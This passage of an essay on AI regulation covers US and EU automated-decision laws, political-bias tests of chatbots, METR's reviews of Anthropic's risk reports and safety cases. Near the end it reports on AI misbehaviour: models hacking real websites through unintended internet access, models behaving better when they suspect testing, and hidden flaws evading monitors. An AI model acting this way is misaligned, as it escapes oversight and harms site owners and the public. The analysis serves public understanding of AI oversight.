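Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses objected, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 without ever putting it into effect. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the new law moves toward "transparency, disclosure and consumer rights" and away from required risk management and impact assessments.

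The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that plays more than a trivial part in a decision about someone's job, loan, housing, insurance, health care or education. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a company must tell people it uses such technology and, after a refusal, describe in plain language what part the technology played. The person can correct wrong facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores and protected evaluations". She can therefore fix a late payment recorded by mistake, but she can't dispute how many points it took off her score.

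The developer must give the companies that use its system a description of its purpose, known limitations and the kinds of data behind it. The explanation is due within 30 days, and the person can also ask for meaningful human review, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the law. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation first. People can still sue under older discrimination laws, and the developer and the company using its system then share liability according to fault.

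Some of this may change. Colorado's attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on October 26, 2026. One open question was how much influence a system must have before the law applies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended.

California's rules for automated decisions start on the same day but apply only when a system "substantially replaces" human judgment. They don't cover a company if a reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other information and has authority to overrule it. Wilson's experiment suggests that these conditions may not ensure independent judgment, since a reviewer could meet all three and still follow the machine nine times out of ten. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in the SCHUFA case, where it considered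 whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets more requirements for the system itself. Its high-risk category includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except to detect fraud, as well as hiring tools and AI that prices life and health insurance. A developer of such a system must examine its data for possible biases, document the system, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

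| Rule | What it asks about the system | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, for systems that score age | Accepted statistical methods and continued ability to predict | The lender, then bank examiners |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Disclosure of its purpose, limits and part in a refusal | The attorney general, and a human reviewer if the applicant asks |
| EU AI Act | Suitable data, a search for bias, accuracy and human oversight | Usually the developer itself, then public authorities |
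| SafeRent settlement | Validation before scoring people with vouchers | An outside organization that the plaintiffs accept |

None of the three laws sets a limit on how unequal a system's results may be. They mostly define a good system by procedure, as Regulation B does. Regulation B generally stops lenders from collecting sensitive information such as ethnicity, but the EU lets developers process it, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias.

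### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government also now requires its agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", under an order President Trump signed in July 2025 called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the first principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

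The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI answers, and it cites an AI system that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in images. Those images were inaccurate, but critics say an order that names one side's ideas as the source of bias is not neutral itself.

The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to revise their buying procedures. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts and collect basic documents from the vendor, including a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as bias test results, but the guidance prescribes no particular test or pass mark. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

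The ban on encoding judgments resembles Regulation B as amended in 2026 because it depends on the developer's purpose. If a model leans to one side only because its training text did, nobody encoded the slant on purpose, just as a lender can choose a predictive credit variable without intending to harm a group. The principle that a model should be neutral could still cover the slant, but an agency would need some way to measure it.

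### How a test of even-handedness works

Anthropic published such a measure for its Claude models in November 2025. It works as follows:

1. The company chose 150 political topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay, a story or a joke.
2. For every topic and task it wrote two prompts from opposite sides, which made 1,350 pairs. One might ask for an essay arguing that voter identification laws protect elections, and the other for an essay arguing that they keep people from voting.
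3. The model answered the two prompts separately.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both answers and judged whether they were equally thorough and helpful. It also noted whether each acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused.
5. The company reported the share of pairs that passed.

A pair fails if the first essay has four paragraphs of evidence and the second has two paragraphs full of warnings. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these.

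Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to do the grading, which raises the worry that it favored Claude. Most of the evidence that scorecards beat loan officers likewise came from Fair Isaac. But there is fairly good evidence that the grading wasn't self-serving. Two competitors finished ahead of Claude, and when GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models could still share a slant, since companies train them on much of the same text, and their agreement would not reveal it.

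A percentage also doesn't show which side the failures favored. If 10 pairs out of 100 fail, the score is 90% whether all 10 favored the left or 5 favored each side. The test also depends on which pairs its designers thought of, just as a scorecard depends on what its developers counted as a bad loan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on American politics and on single exchanges rather than long conversations.

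The two federal principles also conflict in a more basic way. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that a vaccine causes a disease, another asks for an essay arguing that it does not, and all the evidence supports one side. Two equally confident essays would pass a test of symmetry but fail a test of truthfulness. Someone has to decide before the test which disputes have two reasonable sides, and the final percentage does not show what they decided.

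OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, scores single answers. It has five questions on each of about 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades each answer for five faults, such as expressing a political opinion of its own, dismissing the user's view or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

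It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure depends on how many answers concern politics. If one in a hundred does, 0.01% of all answers is 1% of the political ones.

### What users see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions, and collected about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users saw less slant.

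This does not contradict Anthropic's result. A model may write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when someone simply asks a question. The two studies also used different models. Perception is an imperfect guide, because an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. But Westwood and his colleagues come closest to a test of results, because they define neutrality by how people on both sides receive the answers.

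Many other outside tests gave models a political questionnaire and plotted the answers on a chart. But Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that the answers changed when models could reply freely instead of being forced to choose an option, and when the wording changed slightly.

The comparison with credit scoring fails here because no later event reveals which answer about abortion was the neutral one. A lender can wait 18 months and see who paid, so both sides of the argument agree on what "accurate" means, even if they disagree about fairness. There is also no equivalent of the refused applicant, who can demand reasons and go to court. The federal principles protect the government as a buyer but give no rights to members of the public who use the same model.

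Outsiders can test some AI models for bias themselves. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can put the same questions to a public model and count the results. Outsiders could not do that with Ward's 26 scorecards, and job applicants cannot do it with Workday's software.

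## Who has to show that advanced AI is safe

Anyone can ask a public AI model political questions and count the answers. The safety of *advanced AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, is much harder to check from outside. Developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, act against the people who run it, or speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to check the next model. A few companies hold most of the evidence about these dangers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the public has learned about the technology's risks mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

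### What developers offer as evidence

The simplest evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a developer gives to a model and marks. Anthropic's CoBench, for example, measures how often a model finds the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the company's strongest model scored 62.8% in August 2026, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A lender also chooses its own cut-off, but it can check that choice by counting how many loans went bad above and below it. Nobody can check the 85% that way, because no company has yet replaced its research staff with a model.

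A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will take more precautions. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company plans to take steps such as logging and analyzing all critical AI development. But it can rewrite the policy, and it changed the wording of two thresholds between its February and August risk reports. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

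Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models up to July 15. It raised the rating for the risk of a model deliberately causing serious harm from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has strictly defined these terms. By contrast, 60 points on the invented scorecard described earlier meant odds of 8 to 1, which a lender could check.

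Some developers also let outsiders review their evidence. The best-known reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Donors fund it, and it takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The terms differ from one review to the next. METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in a text that Anthropic could edit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on far more material.

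| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | It could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| October 2026, deliberate harm by models | The internal version of the August risk report | It could veto the review or remove passages, but did neither |
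| November 2026, AI research at Anthropic | About 11 weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | It could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Even a limited review can find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim in an earlier report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

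### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

In November, METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. If each model helps build the next, new models may come sooner, and there may be less time to check each one.

Between August and October, a small METR team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, as well as data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The team's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, an increase in the rate from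 10 points a year to 19 would be a speed-up of 1.9.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Staff polls about their own work | About 12 |

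The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The tasks also had clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to open-ended research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists these limits but still considers the main finding significant. The benchmark figures alone would support a much weaker claim than "twice as fast", but the team's confidence also came from other evidence.

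The staff polls measured something different from the other estimates, which they appear to contradict. Employees used emoji in an office chat to report how much faster AI made their own work. When Anthropic published an earlier figure of this kind, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it.

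Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a large gain in researchers' productivity can produce only a small gain in overall AI progress. Better models come from better methods and more computing power, and AI was speeding up only the methods. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

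METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the faster progress. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration and much of its evidence that AI was the cause. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

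Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. This reason is plausible, and better than most claims of trade secrecy, because it concerns public safety as well as profit. The cuts probably did not make METR's verdict more favorable, since it was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own August report, but readers cannot check this for themselves.

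The data behind insurance scores were private too, and Commissioner Harbour complained in 2007 that the Federal Trade Commission had not used its power to demand them. METR has no such power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would resemble the European rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which a company claiming a trade secret must show it to an authority that can weigh the claim. With a subpoena, someone other than the company would decide what had to stay secret, though the evidence would not be made public.

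### Which side of two

Under Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, AI research crosses a threshold when the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. The threshold is meant as an early warning of the danger Anthropic fears most, a much larger, self-reinforcing acceleration.

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR read an internal version that was less definite. The central estimate there was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

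The public sentence matched the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, so a reader would probably have assumed a wider margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so whoever has the burden of proof fails, whether the company has to show that the figure is below 2 or critics have to show that it is above. Critics are at a further disadvantage because they cannot see most of the evidence. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. The wording "observe *or expect*" makes the threshold easier to meet, because the company does not need to wait for proof.

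Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

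The announcement came in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. American securities law can make a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors or omits important facts. Investors therefore had a stronger legal claim to know about the threshold than the rest of the public, who face the same risk.

### The rules in force

American federal law does not generally require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On paper, then, the government has to find a reason to object to a release.

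In practice, however, the government has restricted releases. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not offer them again until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name.

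In a normal licensing system, applicants carry the burden of proof but can read what they have to prove. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would satisfy the government or whether it asks every company for the same thing. By contrast, bank examiners in 1997 published what they would look for in a scorecard.

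California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. California's law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Regulation B's definition of a statistically sound credit scoring system likewise sets no minimum accuracy.

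The EU puts more of the burden on developers. Under its AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must support the argument, and the European Commission can reject the claim. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Several large developers have also signed a voluntary code under which they explain to the Commission why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But developers still do most of the testing and propose the level of risk they will accept.

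### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

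David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In regulatory capture, an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The history of scoring gives this objection some force. Fair Isaac gained customers from rules it had opposed, because scorecards made it easier for lenders to show they were complying. Some small lenders could not afford scorecards. A large AI company could also pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. But Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and Fair Isaac never asked Congress for anything that would have given the government that kind of power over its products.

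Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, that the company will accept evaluators even if its rivals do not, but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. A company would take this position if it sincerely feared losing to less careful rivals, or if it simply did not want to lose. Its motives matter less than who would write the tests. In 1975 Congress heard about credit scoring from several companies but did not learn that Fair Isaac had supplied the information.

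Reviewers of advanced AI depend on the companies in similar ways. Anthropic wrote the threshold, adapted the index and decided which data METR could see. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence in its tests of GPT-5. METR is more independent than Congress's witnesses were, because it chose its own methods and said publicly where the company had limited it. But a government that wanted to test these models without the companies' help would need its own experts and the power to demand data.

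### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer or operator has to make the argument, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before then, operators had mainly followed detailed rules, and inspectors checked that they complied. When a safety case is required, an operator who cannot explain why a platform is safe may not run it, even if nobody can show that it is dangerous.

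Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe;
- safeguards would stop it if it tried;
- it would behave well even if it could cause one;
- trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm becomes harder to make as models improve, so developers have to rely more on other safety arguments, which need evidence about how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

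Anthropic's August report is similar to a safety case. It makes eight claims about deliberate harm by models, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that monitoring would probably catch serious misbehavior. For each kind of risk, it covers the chance of the problem, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss.

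Those three factors are not independent, as Mowshowitz's objections to the report show. In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and monitors miss 10% of harmful acts. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% chance that the model has the flaw and monitors miss a given harmful act. But a model whose flaw escaped every test is probably good at hiding things. If monitors would miss 80% of its harmful acts, the chance is 1.6%, eight times as high. The invented scorecard had the same problem when it multiplied the ratios for home ownership and years in a job as if they were unrelated.

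Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice a serious failure. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only during a later review. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this itself, but the late discovery is evidence against relying heavily on monitoring.

Unlike a British safety case, the report could not be rejected by a regulator. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to order an outside review but had not done so.

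Even a regulator cannot ensure that a safety case is more than paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. Lenders had also learned that they could answer a regulator's question with a documented procedure, but documents showing that a lender had followed its scorecard did not show whether the scorecard was fair.

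### How much a benchmark score can show

A benchmark score is usually an average over one try at each question, so it does not show how consistent a model is. Two models can have the same score even if one always fails the same few questions and the other fails occasionally on any of the questions.

Two models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in safety. Suppose each refuses 97% of requests for help with a weapon. One always fails on the same 3% of requests. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any request, so someone who asks it the same question 23 times has about an even chance of getting help (1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 50%). A test that asks each question once would give both models about the same score.

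A developer who argues that a model cannot help make a weapon needs to know the best it can do at that task, and a low score may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt. The model's worst performance matters instead when the developer claims that it will reliably refuse.

Benchmarks also stop being useful once models get nearly every task right, because they can no longer show how much better the next model is. A security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had reached this point. Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure. Credit scorecards instead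 became less accurate as borrowers changed, but lenders could see this in their own records.

### How advanced AI differs from a scorecard

A lender soon learns whether its scorecard works, because some borrowers default every month. Developers of advanced AI can count minor failures, but severe ones are rare. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without one. Willis's developer used only 1,000 loans to build and test a scorecard. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a model used a billion times would fail 100,000 times.

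The 30,000 trials would also have to resemble real use. A scorecard gives an applicant the same points whether or not an examiner is watching. Advanced models often suspect they are being tested, and some behave better when they do, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Fair Isaac told consumers that its scores were "fair and objective". Anthropic, by contrast, has said that if the world could effectively slow AI development to gain time to deal with its implications, "that would likely be a good thing", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Such warnings from a developer give regulators a reason to ask for evidence. Credit regulators rarely had that reason, since lenders and Fair Isaac told them that scores solved a problem.

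But a company can warn about AI in general and still reassure people about its own models, as Anthropic did when it rated their risks "low". Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down the danger. A warning can also be good for business because it suggests the product is powerful. Still, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own danger threshold when the public estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 and no outsider could have proved that it had.
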